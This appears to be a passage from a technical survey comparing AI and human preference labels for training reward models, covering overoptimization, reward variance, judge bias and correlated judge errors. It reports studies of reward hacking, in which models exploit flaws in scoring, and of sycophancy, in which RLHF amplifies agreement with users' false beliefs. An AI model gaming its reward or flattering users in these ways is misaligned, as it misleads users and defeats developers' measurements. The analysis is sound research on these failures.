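Pretraining can also affect a reward model that learns from human labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families, Llama and Gemma, on the same comparisons. They had the models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma models to words about relationships.

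The gap narrowed with more data, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. When Christian and colleagues tried a third family, Qwen, that many comparisons still did not largely remove the gap. If people label some of these comparisons and an AI labels the rest, reward models trained on the two sets may therefore have similar leanings because they started from the same pretrained model.

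### Where a weak labeler disagreed with people

What a learner already knew can't explain why it would do better with one set of labels than another. An obvious explanation is that the better set has fewer errors. Tao and Li report enough detail to check this in their experiment, where policies trained on a tiny model's labels did about as well as policies trained on human labels.

Let d be the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels disagree, and let a be the share of those disagreements in which the AI picked the response with the higher gold reward. On all other pairs, the labels are identical and therefore equally accurate. On the disagreements, the AI is right in a share a of cases and the person is right in a share 1 − a, so

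AI accuracy − human accuracy = d × a − d × (1 − a) = d(2a − 1)

The AI labels are more accurate than the human labels only if a, the share of disagreements in which the AI's choice has the higher gold reward, is above one half. OPT-125M agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, so the disagreement rate d is 0.394. Its choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of the disagreements, so a is 0.443. The difference in accuracy, d(2a − 1), is 0.394 × (0.886 − 1), or about −4.5 percentage points. The AI labels were therefore less accurate than the human labels as measured by the gold reward, so label accuracy can't explain why the resulting policies scored as well as those trained on human labels.

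The size of the errors helps explain this. Where OPT-125M agreed with people, the chosen response beat the rejected one by an average of 2.27 points of gold reward. Where they disagreed, the response it chose was worse by only 0.36 points on average. These pairs were also harder for GPT-4 to judge. When Tao and Li asked it about each pair ten times, it gave its more frequent answer 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed.

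Tao and Li also trained OPT-1.3B on different subsets of the labels, and on human labels with 39.4% reversed at random. For each set of labels, the table shows the average gap in gold reward between chosen and rejected responses, and the trained policy's improvement over the original OPT-1.3B. The gaps marked "about" are estimates based on the average gap of 1.52 for all human labels.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with people | Gap in gold reward | Policy's gain |
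|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all | 100% | 1.52 | +2.41 |
| Human labels, random 60.6% of pairs | 100% | about 1.52 | +2.35 |
| OPT-125M, all | 60.6% | 1.23 | +2.61 |
| OPT-125M, only where it agreed with people | 100% | 2.27 | +2.56 |
| OPT-125M, only where it disagreed | 0% | −0.36 | +1.79 |
| Human labels, 39.4% randomly reversed | 60.6% | about 0.32 | +1.69 |
| Human labels, only the reversed ones | 0% | about −1.52 | −0.69 |

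The gain follows the gap in gold reward more closely than it follows agreement with people. OPT-125M's labels and the randomly reversed labels agreed with people equally often. But the random reversals fell on clear-cut pairs as often as on close ones and removed about four fifths of the gap, while OPT-125M's errors removed only a fifth.

Gaps above about 1.2 all gave similar gains, from 2.35 to 2.61, a spread within the variation between individual runs. Human labels were somewhat better than OPT-125M's, but the difference apparently could not produce a better policy with this learner and training recipe.

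### Labels or ordinary fine-tuning?

The gain of 1.79 is the strangest result in the table, because every label in that set contradicted a person's choice. Tao and Li take it as a sign that the weak labels still contained useful information. But their method fine-tunes the policy to imitate the chosen responses before applying DPO. The original OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2, while the chosen responses in this set averaged 5.17, so learning to imitate them could raise the score a great deal even if the labels were no better than random.

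A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to separate the two stages. They show that, if chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

starting probability × (probability among chosen / probability among rejected)^(1/β)

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the labels are random, the same kinds of response appear among the chosen and the rejected. The ratio is then 1, and DPO leaves the fine-tuned model as it was.

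Two sets in the table had gaps close to zero (−0.36 and about 0.32) and almost the same gains (1.79 and 1.69). The simplest reading is that fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced nearly all of the 1.79. This is an inference, because Tao and Li do not report the policy's score between fine-tuning and DPO. The policy could also have learned something from the disagreements that the average gap doesn't capture, such as a preference for answering over asking a clarifying question.

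In another test, they skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained on all of OPT-125M's labels, and the gain fell from 2.61 to 1.61. With human labels, it fell from 2.41 to 1.55. By this rough measure, fine-tuning added about one point on top of DPO. It could have added more by itself, because both stages teach the policy to write more like the chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues likewise found that improving the chosen responses consistently helped DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

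The labels still mattered. The policy trained only on reversed human labels ended up 0.69 points below where it started, even though human-rejected responses averaged 4.23, well above the original model's score, and imitating them should also have helped. Labels that were consistently wrong about clear-cut pairs more than cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning.

### Why a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster

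When training uses a separate reward model, a less accurate one can produce a better policy within a given amount of training, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the responses a policy is likely to write.

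Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt with equal probability. Two reward models score them as follows, from worst response to best.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with compressed scores | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Less accurate, with spread-out scores | 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 1.0 | 5 of 6 | 0.16 |

In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response, a training step changes that number in proportion to

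probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

For the best response, the accurate model gives a push of 0.25 × 0.015 and the less accurate one gives a push of 0.25 × 0.675, which is 45 times as strong. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also change the variance, so they put all the reward models on the same scale before running their experiments.

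In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and used a separate model as the gold reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores so that their variance was only 0.11. Training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance alone and 0.94 for variance combined with accuracy.

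For the first few passes, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training directly on the gold reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and could start to fall. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Reward variance could help explain the Claude 4 Sonnet result. The reward model trained on ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels, yet the assistant trained with it learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Coherent labels contradict one another less often than labels from many people, so they may lead to more widely spread scores. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of two labeling prompts, the less accurate reward model also trained the better policy. Neither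 they nor Wen and colleagues report the reward variance of their models, though it would be easy to measure by scoring a sample of the starting policy's responses with each reward model.

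## What happens when a policy is trained on inherited errors

A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, but training changes which responses the policy produces. It favors responses that score high, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. A reward model that is more accurate on average can therefore produce a worse policy if the policy learns to produce the few responses that the reward model badly overrates.

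### Picking the best of 16

Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for error. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of about 1.97.

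Part of that score is error. Gao and colleagues prove that in this case selection divides the winner's score between quality and error in proportion to their variances. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance (1/1.25), so the winner's quality averages 1.58 and its error 0.39. Errors average zero across all responses, but a response is more likely to win if its error raises its score. With a perfect reward model, the winner's quality would average 1.77.

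Errors like these make selection less effective but do no other damage. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses raises the chosen response's quality to 2.91 and its error to 0.73. Error still makes up a fifth of the score, and choosing from more responses still improves quality.

### Rare large errors

A second reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses perfectly and adds 10 to the score of the other one, whatever its quality. It is much better than the first by the usual measures, ranking 99.9% of pairs correctly instead of 85%, with an average squared error of 0.10 instead of 0.25. The table shows the average quality of the response each model picks.

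| Responses to choose from | Frequent small errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| 128 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| 1,024 | 2.91 | 1.35 |

A set of 16 responses rarely contains an overrated one, but a set of 1,024 has a 64% chance of containing at least one. If it does, an overrated response will almost certainly be chosen, even though its quality is usually ordinary. A test on a few hundred pairs would probably miss the problem.

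Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a more extreme version in which the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve. They proved that a policy can then raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero and its quality stays the same.

For example, suppose errors larger than x occur with probability 1/x². A policy could raise the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. That adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08, compared with 1.8 for picking the best of 16 responses. If the policy instead favors errors above a million, it needs them in only one response in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.00015. The KL penalty is small because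 nearly all the policy's responses stay the same.

If errors instead have thinner tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. The first model's scores looked close to normally distributed on text written by a language model, and the second's looked close to normally distributed on random text. They also searched for strange text that the first model would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails were therefore probably not a problem for these two models, but the researchers note that errors and quality are unlikely to be independent in practice.

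### When a favored feature begins to do harm

Length bias is a clear case of dependence. Suppose responses vary in substance and length, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the usual length is also the best one:

quality = substance − length²

score = substance + 0.5 × length

Length here is measured from the usual length, and the reward model has inherited a bonus of 0.5 for longer responses. If substance and length are independent and normally distributed, the policy that best balances score against the KL penalty raises each feature's average in proportion to its weight in the score, so length grows half as fast as substance.

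| Rise in substance | Rise in length | Change in score | Change in quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.50 | +1.00 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | +5.00 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | +7.50 | −3.00 | 22.5 |

Early in training, the policy gains more from substance than it loses from length. By the third row it has lost the whole gain, but the score doesn't show this because it keeps rising at the same rate.

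In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they called overoptimization. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-n sampling followed

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Quality in the length example follows the same formula. They chose it from experiments with up to 1,000 candidate responses, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log d in place of the second d fitted better. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem smaller. Varying the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not give a better gold reward at the same divergence.

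Their labels contained no random errors, so overoptimization can happen without noise. They think the main cause was that the policy moved beyond the kinds of response in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and a reward model that learns this will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### Do cleaner labels prevent it?

Dubois and colleagues seem at first to have found otherwise. Win rates rose and then fell as they optimized harder with crowdworkers' labels, and with AI labels they had deliberately made noisy. With labels from GPT-4 and a single prompt, which were much more consistent, win rates did not fall, even when they chose the best of 1,024 responses. Further tests suggested that randomly flipping labels could by itself cause the decline. This may be because flipped labels make a reward model depend more on simple features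 such as length, as Wu's experiments found.

However, GPT-4 also judged the policies trained on its labels. If GPT-4 prefers long answers, a policy that writes longer and longer ones will keep winning. The result therefore shows that consistent labels let a reward model track its labeler's preferences further, but it provides little evidence about whether people would keep preferring the responses. When people judged the responses, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels did worse than the one trained on human labels.

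The two studies also optimized to different degrees. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,024 candidates and 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached. Most of Gao and colleagues' reward models were far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues used. Cleaner labels probably delay the decline without preventing it.

Aouad and colleagues give a rough rule for how far to optimize. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by at most log 500, or 6.2. For best-of-n sampling, 500 times as much data would justify at most 500 times as many candidates. Their experiments support the predicted effect of data on the best achievable gold reward, but did not test the rule with policy training.

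The rule applies only to errors caused by having too few labels. In these experiments, the gold reward also produced the labels, so the labels were unbiased. When labelers favor longer responses, collecting more comparisons does not delay the decline.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses should help with errors outside the original data. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward in proportion to log k. They derived this from their formula and did not test it experimentally. AI labelers make such rounds much cheaper, but if the labeler is biased, the new labels in every round will be too.

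### How a small preference becomes a habit

A policy can exaggerate even a bias that its reward model has learned accurately. Suppose labelers choose a response that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. As with the 60% preference for longer responses, the reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. If the two kinds of response otherwise score alike, the policy that best balances the score against a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of agreeing by

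e^(gap/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

The table follows a policy that agreed with the mistake 30% of the time before training.

| KL weight β | Odds multiplied by | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

The labelers' preference is 60–40 in every row, but with a weak penalty the policy produces the preferred behavior almost every time. Real training stops before reaching this ideal policy, so these figures are upper limits for the example.

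Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Training makes it more common on a prompt exactly when agreeing with the user is positively correlated with e^(score/β) among the starting policy's responses. This quantity grows exponentially with the score, so the highest-scoring responses count most when the penalty is weak. A few sycophantic responses with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if sycophantic responses score lower on average.

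They measured how often rewards favor agreeing with a mistaken user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made sycophancy more common, and on the rest it made sycophancy less common.

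The reward models therefore scored the correction higher on most prompts, and the average across prompts would show no problem. A developer would have to examine the prompts separately to see that optimization was making responses to about a third of them worse. The responses were written under instructions to agree or correct, so the share of affected prompts could differ in ordinary use.

Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by a model. For AI labels, that argument works only if the AI labeler favors agreement less than people do. If it has the same 60–40 preference, the calculation above gives the same result.

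Response length grows in a similar way. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers modestly preferred longer responses, and using a reward model to select the best of 16 responses raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. In He and colleagues' experiments with AI labels, helpful responses also more than doubled in length, though part of this growth may be justified.

A habit can also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training, which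 can happen when responses containing a rewarded habit become training data for a later stage.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI reconstructed this accident without a controlled comparison, but the habit was odd enough to be easy to trace. A slight increase in flattery or confidence would be much harder to notice.

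### Traits that pass from a judge to a student

Length and flattery are visible in the responses, but two studies from 2026 found that a judge can also pass on a preference unrelated to the text it evaluates. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that favored a particular animal to label responses that didn't involve animals. Students trained on the labels came to favor that animal.

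With DPO, the student's preference rose by about 5 points for one animal and 10 for another, compared with a control. The effect was weakest for a third animal. A second round of labeling and training sometimes strengthened the effect. Magistrali and colleagues used copies of one 7-billion-parameter model as judge and student. Their main method also relied on the judge's internal probabilities, so it is less clear whether ordinary written verdicts would transmit a trait as well.

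*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a judge's trait can transfer to a student when the judge's scores serve as the reward in a standard form of reinforcement learning. It established transfer in 17 of 48 settings, with students of between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07, and in several settings the student's choices barely changed. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between judges eliminated the transfer, which is strong evidence that the scores carried the trait.

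When judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' own answers also showed undesirable dispositions in some cases. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer of the animal preferences when the judges came from a different model family. Using a labeler unrelated to the learner may therefore reduce the risk, though such small effects are easy to miss. Inspecting the labeled responses would not help much, because a reader would see no sign of the trait.

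### Training on a model's own consistent answers

When a model supplies its own training signal, as in Internal Coherence Maximization, there is no way to choose an unrelated labeler. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied related methods, which train a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts, formats or wordings. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In most of these, a "label" is a whole response that the learner imitates, so the results apply only indirectly to preference labels.

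In the table, the share of runs covers all seven methods and all model sizes. The average changes, in percentage points, cover only the five methods that refine, score or filter the model's own responses.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change, 7–20B models | Average change, 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a task's scoring (reward hacking) | 63% | −9.1 | +23.0 |
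| Broad misbehavior after narrow training on bad advice | 72% | −1.8 | −22.2 |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50% | −0.3 | −25.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +4.2 | +8.2 |

Consistency training can therefore reduce a fault or entrench it. Africa and Mani suggest that it reinforces whatever a model does reliably and weakens behavior that varies between attempts. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This could also explain the reversal at 70 billion parameters if larger models exploit scoring flaws more consistently, but that is a guess based on ten runs.

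The effect of training also depends on the starting model. The sycophantic models already agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average. Training raised the rate by 20 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and had almost no effect in the version that had already had ordinary post-training.

In a control experiment, models learned from one of their own responses per prompt, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7 points and sycophancy hardly changed. Four of the five methods that refined, scored or filtered responses raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that learning from self-written text weakens the less stable faults, while selection strengthens sycophancy. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and in most of their tests, higher-scoring responses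 were not noticeably more sycophantic.

The test closest to RLHF used one of the Skywork reward models, built from carefully checked preferences, to choose which responses to imitate. Sycophancy still increased in 18 of 20 runs, though only slightly, by an average of 1.5 points.

The most surprising result came from changing the source of the labels. In the reward-hacking tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced some of the learner's own responses with responses from either an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the induced fault or the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows how much reward hacking changed after training.

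| Share of responses replaced | From the weaker model | From the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Reward hacking started at 22.8%, so these must be relative changes. On that reading, replacing half the responses left the rate at about 14% with the weaker model and 22% with the stronger one. The stronger model's responses removed nearly all the benefit of training, though they did not make reward hacking worse than it was before training. The two figures in the first row describe the same training and differ by 5 points, which gives some idea of how much runs vary. The effects of the replacements are about four times as large as that difference.

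Africa and Mani offer several explanations. One is that the weaker model's noisier responses add useful variety. They did not test this by adding variety while keeping the source fixed, and the evidence from preference labels gives little reason to expect noise to help. Another is that a model learns better from text like its own than from a much larger model's text. This fits their broader finding that the source of the responses mattered more than how carefully they were selected.

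The improvement also has a simpler possible explanation. The weaker model had never learned the fault, so its responses probably replaced bad examples with better ones. The stronger model's responses should have done the same, unless that model exploited scoring flaws more often or wrote in a way the learner could not easily copy. Counting the faulty responses from each source would help decide between these possibilities. The paper also describes the weaker labeler inconsistently, calling it the instruction-tuned model in one place and the base model in another. Because only one learner and one fault were tested, the result is too little evidence for preferring weak labelers in general, but it is a reason to check how a stronger labeler affects the trained policy before relying on that labeler.

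## How to tell a real gain from an apparent one

A learner can seem to improve because its training labels and the judge that scores it share an error. The gain is only apparent if the learner's answers match the judge's scoring more closely but are no better.

The earlier labeler with the stronger length bias shows how this happens. It was 80% accurate, but the flexible learner trained on its labels always picked the longer response and was only 75% accurate. Suppose a developer has no clean labels and tests both the labeler and the learner against another model's verdicts. The table compares two possible judges, each also 80% accurate. The first errs at random. The second has the labeler's error rates, 56% when the better response is shorter and 8% otherwise, but within each of these groups its errors are independent of the labeler's.

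| Yardstick | Labeler's score | Learner's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Judge with random errors | 68% | 65% | −3 points |
| Judge with the same length bias | 77% | 83% | +6 points |

The judge with random errors understates the loss, while the judge with the length bias reports the 5-point loss as a 6-point gain. Training had discarded the labeler's correct votes for short responses, and the biased judge scored that as an improvement. Both judges are equally accurate, so accuracy alone can't show which one will mistake a loss for a gain.

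For finished responses,

measured advantage = true advantage + judge's bias × difference in the favored feature

Suppose the policy trained on AI labels is worse than the one trained on human labels by 0.1 points of reward, but its responses are one unit longer and the judge adds 0.4 points per unit of length. The measured advantage is +0.3, so the policy trained on AI labels wins 57% of comparisons when it should win 47.5%. If the two policies wrote responses of equal length, the same judge would give the right result.

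### Who judged the main experiments

The risk depends on which labels the judge is likely to share errors with.

| Judge | Experiments | Likely shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lee and colleagues' policies; Dubois and colleagues' main comparison | Habits of human raters, which may favor human labels |
| Held-out human labels | Burns and colleagues' reward models; Lee and colleagues' reward models | Habits of the same annotators |
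| A separate reward model | Tao and Li; Afzali and colleagues | Biases in the data behind that reward model |
| A language model from another family | Lin and colleagues; Tao and Li's check with GPT-4 | Tastes common to language models |
| The labeler or a relative | Dubois and colleagues' best-of-n tests with GPT-4; Wen and colleagues' chat assistants | Most of the labeler's own biases |

An error that labels share with the judge can favor either AI or human labels, and in Dubois and colleagues' main comparison it would have favored human labels. Lee and colleagues' result on harmlessness is the hardest to dismiss, because people were the judges and the learners trained on AI labels did better.

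A judge related to both policies doesn't necessarily favor either one. Tao and Li's main gold reward model started from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and Mistral-7B was also one of their learners. But they compared two copies of that learner, so any general bias toward Mistral's style would have raised both copies' scores.

Even an accurate test can miss differences between models. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two reward models for image descriptions on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, which are claims that the image doesn't support. Learners trained on human and AI labels could likewise tie on one test and differ on another.

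### Judges that favor related models

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own output. Two teacher models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a student copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. Each teacher then compared the two students' responses on two benchmarks. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges.

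The score was 23.6%. At that score, evenly matched students each win about 62% of the time when their own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. With DPO, where the teachers chose between responses instead of writing them, the score fell to 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%.

The DPO result is more relevant to preference labels, though it comes from one pair of labelers and one student. A 3-point shift is small, but so are many of the measured differences between human and AI labels.

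Using judges less closely related to the teachers reduced the leakage. In the fine-tuning experiment, the score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series by the same companies. Much of the effect came from style. In a later test with a different student and a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic cues cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges favored their own students' responses even though they recognized them no better than chance.

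With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, the leakage score was about zero for one student and 1.7% for another. Either judge could still be biased, because the score measures only how far the two judges differ. If both favored long answers equally, they would agree on the winner and the score would be zero.

Judges may also favor their own answers, or those of related models, without any link through training. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. It used four open model families, and no judge scored its own output. In comparisons with other families, Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference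 of 7.6 points.

All four families showed a lift, averaging 6.7 points and ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would have given 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also stronger. Controlling for quality with blind human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it. Text from related models was about twice as predictable to judges, word by word, and accounting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

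*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored related models higher after adjusting for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. These sets carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told which model had chosen them. Judges gave a set a higher score when told it was their own and a lower score when told it was another model's, whether or not this was true. Evaluators should therefore hide authorship, although ordinary text still carries its author's style.

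In most comparisons of human and AI labels, both policies start from the same model, so self-preference affects them about equally. Leakage through the labels is the greater concern because it affects only one policy.

### Different models, same mistakes

Changing the judge helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

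The problem persists in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A preference label has only two options, so two labelers that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

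effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99

Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.44 could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge, who was right 95.5% of the time. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.5% of the time.

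If a labeler and a judge are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the judge repeats 20% of the labeler's mistakes and catches the other 80%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.44, both are wrong on 0.2² + 0.44 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 11%, of pairs, so the judge repeats 55% of the labeler's mistakes and catches only 45%.

A judge from a different company is not necessarily more independent. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Kohli found that each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. On RewardBench, the correlation was 0.11 higher for judges from the same family than for other pairs, so changing family should help somewhat with preference labels. People were more independent than models on the three language tasks, where Kohli estimated that ten human labels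 were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

Correlated mistakes can also hide a real gain. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for judging others. This key overrated weaker models by marking wrong answers they shared with the judge as right, and underrated stronger models by marking their correct answers wrong wherever the judge was mistaken. A learner that has overtaken its judge may therefore look worse than it is.

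### Why more unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

A developer cannot find an error that all the models share by collecting more prompts, AI labels and learner outputs. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds in which everything the developer can observe is the same.

In two hypothetical worlds, each response has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In both worlds, the labeler's score is 2u + z + v. The learner can represent u and z but not v, so with unlimited labels it learns 2u + z. The worlds differ only in true quality, which is 0.5u + v in the first and −0.5u − v in the second. For both the labeler and the learner, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference between score and true quality.

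| World | Labeler minus truth | Labeler's error | Learner minus truth | Learner's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5u + z | 3.25 | 1.5u + z − v | 4.25 | −1 |
| Second | 2.5u + z + 2v | 11.25 | 2.5u + z + v | 8.25 | +3 |

In the first world, v is a merit that the labeler rightly rewards, so ignoring it hurts the learner, while in the second, v is a fault and ignoring it helps. Any rule that uses only the observable data must treat the two worlds alike. A rule that always recommends training on the labels is wrong in the first world, and one that never does is wrong in the second. A rule that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time in one of them.

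Adding labelers doesn't solve this, because their disagreements reveal only the errors they don't share. The exact numbers depend on squared error and a linear learner, but preference labels have the same problem. If every available model prefers confident answers, their labels will look the same whether or not confident answers are better.

### What a few clean labels add

The missing information is small. Li and Cai show that, for such learners,

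gain = average of (label² − learner's score²) − 2 × average of (truth × (label − learner's score))

We can compute the first average without clean labels, and in the example it is 6 − 5 = 1. The label minus the learner's score is v, and the average of truth × v is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. The gains are 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 in the first world and 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3 in the second. We need clean labels only to estimate the average of truth × v, which takes far fewer of them than teaching the learner the whole task.

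The number of clean labels needed to confirm a gain is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. Checking several labelers takes more clean labels if they raise unrelated questions. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 clean labels gave a 90% chance of getting every gain's sign right when all the labelers raised the same question, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. With unrelated questions, the number rose from 175 for 2 labelers to 749 for 256.

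Clean labels must also cover the cases that matter. If one prompt in a hundred concerns medicine, 100 randomly chosen clean labels have a 37% chance of including no medical prompt. A developer worried about errors on a particular kind of prompt should deliberately sample prompts of that kind.

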